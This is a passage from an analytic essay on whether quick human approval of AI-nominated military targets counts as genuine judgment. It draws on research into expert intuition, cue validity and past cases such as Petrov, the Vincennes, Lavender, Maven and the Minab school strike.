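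Their position also supports fast approval less than it first appears to. They treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness and overload deplete. A veteran uses little of it on each decision and a novice uses a lot, but either can run out, and should then rest or hand over the work. So a veteran's first quick approval of the day may be sound and the four-hundredth worthless. They say that commanders should by default not use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and that a commander who knows little about a system should first try simpler software or human subordinates. They also list automation bias and confirmation bias among the limits that armies must plan for, and say that confirmation bias is highly relevant to decision-support systems. Wood has argued separately that some weapons may permissibly attack without human oversight at the time. He therefore doesn't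 think that everything depends on the final approval, which puts him closer to Santoro on this point than one would expect.

Santoro also shares an assumption about rules with Wood and Rebera. Santoro thinks that engineers can write down any reliable human cue. Wood and Rebera reply that this kind of sensitivity would probably have been written down already if it could be, and conclude that nobody can do it. The nurses' cues don't fit either view very well, because people used them for years before anyone put them into words.

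*Mind over Machine* (1986), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, gives reasons to think that recognition can be intelligent without deliberation. The brothers described learners who begin with explicit rules and gradually stop needing them. In ordinary conditions, they wrote, an expert doesn't solve problems or make decisions, and just does what normally works. Hubert Dreyfus called this absorbed activity "skilled coping". In one demonstration, the brothers had a chess master add numbers read out at about one a second while he played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He more than held his own, which suggests that conscious calculation wasn't producing his moves, though the demonstration tested only one player.

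Armies would have difficulty relying on Dreyfus's account, though. If experts who are coping well don't make decisions, a government can hardly point to the expert's response as the human decision it promised. The Dreyfus brothers also thought that experts should reflect on their intuitions when the stakes are high and there is time.

Peter Railton, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), more directly disputes the premise that recognition doesn't weigh reasons. He argues that the emotional system learns about risks and values from experience, so a feeling of unease can carry information from many earlier cases. A doctor's unease about a patient may reflect how much similar signs mattered in the past. On this account, the weighing happened during that earlier learning, not in the moment. This is plausible for the nurses, who cared for many babies and saw which ones became ill.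 If a supervisor has never found out which strikes hit the wrong people, the feeling would carry little information.

### Whether the choice would have changed

Some quick choices clearly count as judgment, while others are just clicks. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a way to distinguish them in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about what makes people morally responsible for their actions. They ask whether the process that led to an action responds to reasons, which they test by keeping the process the same and imagining different facts. The process passes if a person using it would recognize good reasons to act differently, in a pattern that makes sense, and would act on such a reason in at least one of the imagined cases. The process must also be the person's own.

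Fischer and Ravizza's idea about responsibility can be adapted to judgment, so that a choice counts as judgment if it would have changed had the relevant facts been different. Their requirement that the choice change in at least one such case is too lenient for targeting, because a supervisor who would stop one bad strike in a thousand would meet it. The choice has to change fairly regularly when the facts do.

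Suppose that software correctly identifies a large truck as a missile launcher, and three supervisors each approve the target in five seconds. The first has studied launchers for years and recognises it. The second has no idea what a launcher looks like from above and goes by a feeling. The third approves everything. All three are right, and an observer across the room would see no difference between them. If the software instead mislabels a crane lorry as a launcher, the first supervisor rejects it. The second might approve or reject it, but for reasons unrelated to the crane. The third approves it as before, so only the first supervisor was judging what was on the screen.

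They can be hard to tell apart. In a hypothetical example, each receives 100 nominations, of which 90 are launchers and 10 are crane lorries.

| Supervisor | Launchers approved, of 90 | Crane lorries approved, of 10 | Approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises launchers | 88 | 1 | 99% |
| Guesses, approving nine in ten | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The supervisor who guesses and the one who approves everything have the same success rate among their approvals, which is the software's own rate. Counting rejections doesn't show whether a supervisor is judging. The guesser looks more conscientious for turning down ten nominations, but nine of those were real launchers. Over all 100 decisions, the guesser is right 82 times and the supervisor who approves everything is right 90 times, so a guesser who thinks they are exercising judgment can do worse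 than someone who doesn't try to.

Someone who approves every target may still have a good reason. If the artillery targeter who kept clicking "accept" would have stopped once the software got worse, his habit depended on how well the software worked. In that case he was judging the software, perhaps soundly, rather than the truck. That judgment might satisfy the Pentagon's directive, but he would need some way to find out when the software got worse.

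The test has to specify which facts are relevant. The officers in Gaza who mostly checked the person's sex would presumably have changed their answer if the target had been a woman, but perhaps not if he had been a shopkeeper. So a person can exercise judgment on one question but not on another during the same 20-second check.

Deliberation cannot supply facts that are missing from an image. If a truck is a launcher in one case and a decoy in another, but the two images are identical, even the best analyst will give the same answer to both, and an hour of deliberation won't change that. A supervisor could also spend an hour on the file and write two pages of reasons, but would have approved the strike whatever the file contained. Deliberation therefore doesn't guarantee judgment, and the original argument is also wrong to treat it as necessary.

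### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

The most famous human check on a machine's warning is hard to classify as intuition or deliberation. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the screen showed the alert's reliability as "highest", and Petrov called the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write instead that he took no action. In both accounts, he didn't confirm the attack. The alarm was false, and Forden, Podvig and Postol's best guess is that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors.

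Petrov had about ten minutes to say whether the alarm was real. He probably didn't save the world on his own, though headlines later claimed he did. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says the alerts had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and other officers stood between Petrov and any launch.

Petrov said of his decision, "I had a funny feeling in my gut," according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) says that he insisted to the end of his life that he went more by gut feeling than by logic. But he also gave reasons for the decision. Briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and the alert showed only five missiles. He didn't entirely trust the new system, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. Ground radar also showed nothing.

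Of these reasons, the one about the five missiles is strong, but the radar evidence is weaker than it sounds. Forden and colleagues explain that the radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning, and that the Soviets had added satellites to stretch this to about 30. A real attack therefore wouldn't have appeared on the radars for roughly the first 15 minutes, and WGBH puts Petrov's decision at five minutes. The blank radars may have reassured him, but at that point they were very little evidence of whether missiles were coming.

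Petrov's gut feeling and his reasons may also have come from the same observation. If recognition works as Simon described, seeing five missiles where there should have been hundreds could have made him uneasy before he could explain why. He was also unusually well placed to have a skilled feeling about the warning system, since Russia Matters describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning it. He is probably the closest parallel to Wood and Rebera's animal handler in the history of nuclear weapons.

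But WGBH quotes him giving another explanation: "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." Suppose the screen had shown several hundred missiles and the radars had then confirmed them. An officer persuaded by the small number of missiles would now have reported an attack, while one who had resolved not to start a war would still have called it a malfunction. Many people would prefer the second officer, and there is a good moral case for him. Yet his answer would have been the same whether or not missiles were coming, so he resembles the supervisor who approves everything, except that his fixed answer is the merciful one.

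We can't tell how much each motive contributed. Petrov kept silent for ten years and then told the story many times, so his account of his reasons may have become tidier. Thirty years after the incident, he told the BBC that he had never been sure and put the odds at 50-50, and one correct call at even odds can't establish skill.

### Reasons that someone can state afterwards

Investigators pressed Petrov hard for not having written down the details at the time, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. Their complaint was reasonable, even if he thought they were looking for a scapegoat, because it is difficult to learn from a decision or hold anyone responsible for it if nobody records why it was made. Critics of fast approval could therefore fall back on the view that judgment may require being able to give reasons later, even if it doesn't require weighing them beforehand.

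Accountability is the best argument that judgment requires deliberation. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list accountability as one of three conditions for genuine human control of a weapon, along with moral agency and a fail-safe role for the person. Santoro notes that armed forces already treat honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing differently. To decide which of these caused a bad strike, an investigator has to know what the supervisor saw and how they responded.

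However, much of that can come from a record rather than the supervisor's account of their own thinking. Software can log which image was on the screen, which files the supervisor opened and for how long. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach to disproportionate attacks in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. A court can apply that standard without knowing whether the attacker deliberated or acted on instinct.

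A supervisor's own explanation is also weak evidence. The nurses were often right but at first couldn't say why. Someone who guessed can usually produce a fluent reason, especially by borrowing from the software's label. An army that accepted only approvals with a stated reason would screen out some experts while accepting guesses from people who write well.

The duty to verify is stricter. To verify that a truck is a launcher, a person has to do something that could have shown that it wasn't. A supervisor who would have said yes anyway hasn't checked anything, however good the written reasons are. An expert who looks for five seconds and would have spotted a crane has at least checked that the truck isn't one. But much more checking may be feasible, in which case the expert's glance is still judgment but doesn't fulfill the duty. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the required control depend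 on the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

An expert who can't name the cues behind a judgment could instead cite a track record, such as having been right in 97 of the last 100 cases. An investigator can examine that record, and it is a better reason than most descriptions of a picture. But the expert can cite it only if somebody checked which of the 100 judgments were right.

The original argument therefore fails as a general objection to speed, but it holds against a supervisor who approves everything and against any quick approval that skips comparing civilian harm with military advantage. In the many cases in between, whether a given supervisor recognises targets or guesses depends on two facts that no definition of judgment can settle: whether the screen shows signs that separate real targets from false ones, and whether the supervisor has had a chance to learn them.

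## When an expert's intuition can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein argue that a professional's intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains signs that reliably indicate the fact in question and the professional has had a good chance to learn them. An army could check both conditions for its supervisors without asking them how they think.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" calls an environment "high-validity" if there are stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the results of possible actions. A burning building very probably gives some early sign that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn to sense it. Public information about a company is unlikely to reveal how its stock will do, because the price would already reflect it, so even thirty years of picking stocks can't teach a trader to sense which ones will do well.

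Learning the cues takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed varies a lot. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples. An environment can also have valid cues that an expert has never had the chance to learn. For example, few firefighters have encountered a skyscraper fire with unexpected damage to the heat shielding, though it follows the same physics as any other fire.

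Kahneman and Klein consider both conditions necessary. Where both hold, they expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually. But this doesn't always happen. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Without the conditions, Kahneman and Klein attribute a correct intuition to luck.

### Why confidence is no evidence of skill

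As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how the candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate as before. He named this the "illusion of validity".

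People without skill still get answers that feel right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90 percent at somewhat less selective ones, although checking the answer takes a few seconds. Often people have replaced a hard question with an easier one. A supervisor could do this by judging whether a file looks like a militant's when the question was whether the man is a militant.

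Confidence depends heavily on how consistent the information is, and much less on how good it is. Weak, repetitive evidence therefore makes people overconfident. Suppose a file lists a suspicious contact, membership of a chat group and a high score, and all three come from one intercepted phone. The supervisor sees three consistent items, but they amount to a single piece of evidence.

The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and Kahneman and Klein connect this with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. This doesn't help much in assessing a supervisor, because it means people know their limits best in jobs where feedback has already taught them those limits.

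### Where Kahneman and Klein still differ

In a joint interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said that big corporate decisions don't have high validity but have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman was warier of any expert facing a unique or nearly unique problem. He trusted surgeons more because they had done many operations of the same kind.

They also disagreed about checklists. Klein likes them for repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but he thinks people in an ambiguous situation need expertise to tell whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman thinks ambiguous situations need checklists most, because a list can at least restrain overconfidence. One of his questions is whether the information comes from several sources or from one source repeated in different ways. Asking it would expose the file built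 on a single phone, if the supervisor could see where each item came from.

Kahneman generally advises postponing intuition until the information is in. Klein worries that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights. But Klein said people should never act on a gut feeling without deliberately evaluating it, whereas Kahneman said people under time pressure have to follow their intuition. A supervisor with 20 seconds may have no alternative, but that doesn't make the intuition more accurate.

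### Measuring cue validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave researchers a way to measure these things. In his "lens model", a person can't observe the fact directly and has to judge it through cues. The model uses three correlations, each running from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

- Cue validity is the correlation between the cue and the fact.
- Cue utilisation is the correlation between the cue and the person's judgment.
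- Achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the fact.

If 50 of 100 trucks are missile launchers, and a long tube is visible on 45 of the launchers and 5 of the other trucks, then judging by the tube gives the right answer for 90 trucks and the wrong one for 10. Because the yes and no answers are evenly split, the correlation is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the tube's validity is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Being parked near a base is a much weaker cue, which gives the right answer for 60 trucks and has a validity of 0.2.

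| How the supervisor judges | Cue validity | Cue utilisation | Achievement | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by the tube | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 90 |
| By the tube, but going against it at random for one truck in five | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 74 |
| Always by the parking place | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 60 |

With a single cue, and lapses that have nothing to do with the truth, achievement is just validity times utilisation. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker published an equation for several cues in 1964:

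achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the fact, and Rs is how closely a weighted sum reproduces the person's judgments. G measures how well the two sums agree. C measures what the person gets right that a weighted sum misses, such as knowing that a tube matters only on a truck with stabilising jacks.

If C is zero, achievement can't exceed Re. A supervisor whose screen shows only the parking place will classify about 60 out of 100 trucks correctly, however long they practise, while a coin toss would get 50 right.

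A cue's validity also depends on which cases the person sees. Suppose the software nominates every truck with a tube. The supervisor now gets 50 nominations, 45 of which are launchers. Because all 50 trucks have a tube, the cue that was informative across all 100 trucks can't separate the launchers from the other 5. A supervisor who relies on it will approve all 50, be right 90 percent of the time, and catch none of the mistakes. To catch them, the supervisor needs a cue that the software hasn't already used.

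### Kind and wicked environments

A long record of correct predictions can be worthless as evidence of skill. Early in the twentieth century, a physician became known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease.

Robin Hogarth, a psychologist who studied how people learn from experience, borrowed this story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. Hogarth called an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his comparison of a physician with a meteorologist. A meteorologist's forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a physician acts on a diagnosis, and the treatment changes what happens to the patient.

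*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives a modern example. Doctors who expect a patient to die may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies whether or not the prediction was sound. The absence of visible mistakes is normally some evidence of good judgment, but it is no evidence here because the patient's death would hide any mistake. The typhoid physician could have discovered his error by making some predictions without touching the patients.

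Selection for elite sport has a milder version of the problem, according to *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection*. Selected athletes get coaching, funding and starts, while rejected athletes often lose the chance to prove the selectors wrong. Even a selector who chose at random might therefore see the chosen athletes do better than the rejected ones. Feedback on strikes could be selective too, if it arrives only for approved nominations.

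A later paper, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), separates the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. If the two don't match, the environment is wicked even if the original feedback was perfect. For example, an analyst who learned to spot launchers in open desert could be badly wrong about vehicles in a crowded city.

### Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts

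Some professions meet the conditions much better than others. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) noticed that researchers who studied experts on human behavior tended to find incompetence, while those who studied experts on static things, such as physics problems, tended to find skill. He concluded that both groups of researchers were right about the experts they had studied.

Kahneman and Klein reproduce Shanteau's lists of experts who performed well and experts who performed poorly. The first list includes livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The second includes stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau associated good performance with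 predictable outcomes, experience, good feedback and material that does not change.

A supervisor deciding whether the object in an image is a launcher is doing something close to photo interpretation, while one deciding from phone records and associations whether a man belongs to an armed group is doing intelligence analysis. Based on the lists, it is reasonable to trust a quick judgment about the launcher from someone with the right background, and to doubt one about the man. The lists are only a rough guide, though, because they grade whole occupations from studies more than thirty years old, and photo interpreters of that era weren't necessarily working in seconds.

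Johnston, in *Reducing Analytic Error*, finds a similar split in intelligence work. He says experts recognise patterns better than novices or machines do, but make unreliable forecasts. His comparison with machines predates current image-recognition software, so only the contrast between recognising and forecasting is still useful.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others, and they think it is the rule. Auditors can be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

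Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, and neither can the people watching them. Kahneman argues that this happens because success at one task produces confidence that spreads to another. An analyst who gets quick, clear feedback on short-term predictions may feel just as sure about long-term ones, where feedback is late and ambiguous. A supervisor who is excellent at identifying vehicles could approve a strike on a car with the same confidence, even though the decision depends on who is driving it.

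### Whether warfare is a high-validity environment

Kahneman and Klein mention warfare and poker as environments that are highly valid but very uncertain, meaning that the best moves reliably improve the chances of success even though any one of them may fail. An army could quote this to defend its supervisors' intuition.

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" calls warfare a high-validity environment, but it would be a stretch to apply that remark to identifying targets. The remark is a single line in the paper's conclusions, with no study of war behind it, and it concerns moves. A commander who concentrates forces at a weak point has probably improved the odds, but that is no evidence that a drone image shows who is inside a house. If expertise is usually fractionated, meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, "warfare" is too broad a category to have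 one level of validity. It also includes the work of intelligence analysts, whom the paper lists among the poor performers.

Deception alone doesn't prevent people from learning. Poker players hide their cards and bluff, yet people become very good at the game because they play thousands of hands and often see the cards at the end. A supervisor, however, may never find out what a target really was, and the enemy can deliberately change the cues. *Clarifying the muddle*, which concerns medical decisions, lists accurate records and truthful patients among the things that make mental shortcuts safe, but fighters have every reason to look like civilians. Some signs are hard to fake, such as the tracks a very heavy vehicle leaves in mud, but others stop being reliable once the enemy learns that analysts use them.

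### Formulas and human judges

If a supervisor's cues are weak, perhaps the software should decide. The best-known evidence for this view is a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. It covered 136 studies that compared human judgments with formulas, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the people in 8, while 65 showed no difference.

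Most of these tasks had weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too, only less often, so Kahneman and Klein don't think the results show that people are inept. Statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, and a formula applies them the same way every time, while people waver. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much consistency matters in a study of 29 clinicians who judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a separate formula to imitate each clinician, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Similarly, in the truck example, a formula that always goes by the tube gets 90 right, while the supervisor who wavers gets 74.

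Formulas also outperform people when cues are nearly perfect, because people's attention lapses. A skilled person has a better chance of matching a formula when cues are fairly valid but not nearly perfect. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. Generally, whichever method missed fewer sick patients also wrongly classified more healthy ones as ill. The number of studies was limited, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's view of medicine as a field with fairly valid cues.

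Defenders of machine nomination can still fairly argue that supervisors should rarely overrule properly built software on a hunch. Kahneman and Klein list what building it properly takes: confidence that the formula uses the right variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that won't change enough to make the formula obsolete. The studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed included outcomes that institutions record, such as college grades and the length of a hospital stay. Often there is no comparable record of who really was a militant. If engineers train a program on analysts' opinions instead, it will resemble Goldberg's imitations. It may be more consistent than the analysts, but it will repeat every mistake they share.

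The comparison is also between a person and a formula, whereas a supervisor reviews the formula's output. The 2015 review warns that prediction rules may perform differently when clinicians use them to support their own judgment. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms, but concede that this is difficult because operators tend to become passive.

### Research since 2009

Few specialists seem to reject the two conditions. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has long defended rules of thumb against Kahneman's criticism, also ties expert intuition to extensive training with feedback, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*.

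*Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* adds the requirement that experts be motivated to do enough structured practice. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* reports that the quality of practice probably matters more than the number of hours, so thousands of past approvals do not by themselves qualify a supervisor.

The closest thing to a broad test is Karelaia and Hogarth (2007). *Determinants of linear judgment* pools about fifty years of lens-model studies, and the version published in 2008 covers 249 task environments. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people can reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy and predictable environments. In lens-model research, cognitive performance usually means how well and how consistently people weigh the cues, so they can still be wrong more often where the cues are poor. The finding suggests that Kahneman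 and Klein were somewhat too pessimistic about what people can learn from weak cues. But a supervisor could weigh the available cues about as well as anyone can and still approve many wrong targets.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how each cue relates to the fact being judged. This qualifies the emphasis on rapid results, since an instructor could teach valid cues to people who seldom learn how their own cases turned out. But someone would first have to discover which cues are valid, which requires knowing the outcomes.

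People who already have a skill can apparently use it without feedback on each case. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical specialists and novices looked for blast cells, immature cells whose presence in the blood can be a sign of leukaemia. The specialists scored higher than the novices under all eight combinations of conditions, with and without feedback, although one difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment doesn't show how long the skill would last if feedback stopped for good.

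People who apply the validity condition also risk circular reasoning. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts made long-term forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible. But experts can also fail because they use poor methods. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study that Tetlock later helped to lead, found people who consistently beat others on political questions, mostly over a year or less. They had time to deliberate, so their success doesn't vindicate fast intuition, and it doesn't refute the claim about long-term forecasts. It does show why failure alone can't establish that an environment lacks valid cues.

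The solution is to measure the cues directly. Investigators would take a sample of the nominations, establish independently what each target really was, and see which signs on the screen were associated with mistakes. The hand-check of Lavender's names that the Israeli officers described did part of this, but it produced an error rate, which a supervisor can't use to recognize a wrong name.

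## What would show a supervisor that a nomination is wrong

A supervisor who knows that one in ten nominations is wrong still doesn't know which ones. To find out, the supervisor can judge the target afresh from the evidence, for example by noticing that the supposed launcher is a crane lorry. The supervisor can also judge whether the software is likely to have erred in this case, sometimes without knowing what the object is.

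Judging the target and judging the program's reliability rely on different signs. Snow on the ground doesn't show whether a lorry carries missiles, but it is a good reason to distrust a program trained mostly on pictures of deserts. If the picture is clear enough, an expert on launchers can catch the program's mistakes without knowing anything about the program. Someone who knows the program's weak spots can hold back a nomination even when the picture is too poor to judge.

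### Maven's accuracy on objects, and the harder case of people

Vehicles are the easier case, because a tank's appearance is usually enough to identify it. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its combat trials, at the end of 2017. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, while analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84 percent. Maven's rate reportedly fell below 30 percent in snow. These seem to be the latest public figures comparing Maven with human analysts, and developers have had more than two years to improve the software since. The 80 and 60 percent figures come from different tests, so the difference isn't evidence that Maven got worse.

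The comparison favors having a person check objects. If both rates came from the same 100 pictures, Maven would have failed on 40 and the analysts on 16, so the analysts would have been right about at least 24 of the pictures Maven got wrong. But they may have had more than a few seconds for each picture.

The figures also don't show how many of Maven's nominations are wrong, which a supervisor needs to know. Two programs could each find 60 of 100 tanks, but if one also marks 3 boulders and the other marks 40, the first program's list is 95 percent right and the second's is only 60 percent right.

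A person's membership of an armed group is much harder to check, because it seldom shows in a picture. The usual signs are phone contacts, movements and associations, and the software has probably used them already. To catch a mistake, the supervisor would need a fact the software didn't have, such as that the man calls militants because he drives an ambulance. Buildings fall in between, because their shape is visible from above but a change in their use may not be.

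### What a doubt is worth

A supervisor's doubt, whatever its cause, is useful only if it arises more often for wrong nominations than for right ones. As an invented example, suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations, 10 percent of them wrong, and the supervisor doubts 60 percent of the wrong ones and 15 percent of the right ones.

| | Wrong nominations | Right nominations | Share that are wrong |
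|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor has a doubt | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Supervisor has no doubt | 40 | 765 | 5% |
| All nominations | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A doubt is correct only about 31 percent of the time, but it can still be worth acting on. Rejecting every doubtful nomination prevents 60 wrongful strikes and gives up 135 real targets, or 2.25 targets for each wrongful strike prevented. Rejection is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful strike is at least 2.25 times as bad as a missed target. For a strike on a family home, most people would probably put the ratio much higher. An army that looked only at how often its supervisors' doubts proved correct might mistakenly tell them to stop doubting.

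The odds give the same result. Before the supervisor looks, the odds that a nomination is wrong are 1 to 9. The doubt is four times as common among wrong nominations as among right ones (60 / 15 = 4), so it raises the odds to 4 to 9. The break-even ratio is 9 / 4, or 2.25.

Of the nominations the supervisor doesn't doubt, 765 are right and 40 are wrong, or about 19 to 1. If a wrongful strike is more than about 19 times as bad as a missed target, the army shouldn't strike even these without better evidence. The supervisor's doubt therefore changes the best decision only when a wrongful strike is between 2.25 and about 19 times as bad as a missed target.

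Now suppose the supervisor doubts 30 percent of the wrong nominations and 30 percent of the right ones. The doubted nominations include 30 wrong ones and 270 right ones, so 10 percent of them are wrong, the same share as in the whole list. Rejecting them is therefore no better than rejecting 30 percent of the list at random.

The example leaves out the option of looking again. A 31 percent chance of error is a strong reason to delay a strike while somebody checks, if the target will still be there. The law also doesn't let an attacker decide by a ratio alone, since a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

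### A missile off Kuwait and an airliner over the Gulf

In February 1991 Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley was watching the radar on HMS Gloucester, a British destroyer, when a blip left the Kuwaiti coast and headed for the allied fleet. American A-6 aircraft had been returning by the same route, and on the radar they looked much like an Iraqi Silkworm missile and moved at about the same speed. Riley correctly sensed almost at once that this blip was a missile, and he had it shot down.

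He couldn't explain how he had known. He believed the blip had accelerated, but the recording showed no acceleration, and experts who studied it couldn't see how anyone could have told the difference. Klein suggests an explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998). The missile flew lower than the aircraft, and the radar had trouble picking out low objects against the land, so the missile would have first appeared further from the coast than an A-6 normally did. The late appearance could have looked like extra speed to someone used to seeing aircraft appear closer to the coast.

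If Klein is right, Riley was judging the target from a real sign that he misdescribed. The sign was in the raw radar picture, and software that replaced the blip with a symbol once it had a firm track might have hidden it. But Klein worked out the explanation after the event, to fit one case that became famous because Riley was right. Nobody counted how often officers had the same feeling about a blip that turned out to be an aircraft, so we can't say how often the feeling is wrong.

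In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had better data but still mistook an Iranian airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them and gaining speed. The crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expecting an air attack, and Navy investigators thought they had unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation.

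The aircraft's altitude was a highly valid cue, because an attacking fighter would be unlikely to keep climbing. But altitude appeared only as a number on small displays, not on the large ones in front of the captain. To see a climb, an operator had to remember the last number and compare it with the next while people shouted reports over the headsets. A correct reading on a screen therefore helps supervisors only if they can take it in within the time they have.

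The Vincennes is also a difficult case for measuring human control by how often people disagree with a machine. The machine's data were right, and if the crew had believed them, 290 people would have lived.

### What checking a person's sex can catch

The Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said they mostly checked whether the person was a man, which they could do by listening to a voice. They reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. This is a valid cue for catching cases where the software attached a militant's record to a woman, perhaps because she was now using his phone.

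Checking that a target is male does not reveal when a man has been wrongly nominated. The officers said that Lavender sometimes confused militants with police officers, civil defence workers, relatives, and men with the same name and nickname. Most people in these groups who came up for review were presumably men, so they would pass the check, as would a man who had inherited a militant's old phone.

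Suppose that 10 of every 100 names were wrong, in line with the officers' estimate, and that 2 of those 10 were women. The check removes the 2 women, leaving 8 wrong names among 98, so the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. The real share of women among the wrong names is unknown, but if it were half, the error rate would fall to about 5 percent.

A woman's voice is excellent evidence that a nomination is wrong, because it almost never occurs when the nomination is correct. But it occurs too rarely to catch enough of the wrong nominations. Recognizing a woman's voice also takes no military expertise, and a program could probably do it.

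### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the elections. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays The Atlantic, reported that the causes remained undisclosed. Most of the public details therefore come from unnamed officials and could change.

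According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), investigators found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may help explain why nobody had corrected the database entry.

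The change was visible from above. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

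An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a tool that wasn't connected to the targeting database. Other people reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The site went into Maven under its old label, and Maven included it among the targets recommended for the first day. The software helped put the school on the list, but these accounts don't suggest that an image-recognition program mistook a school for a naval base.

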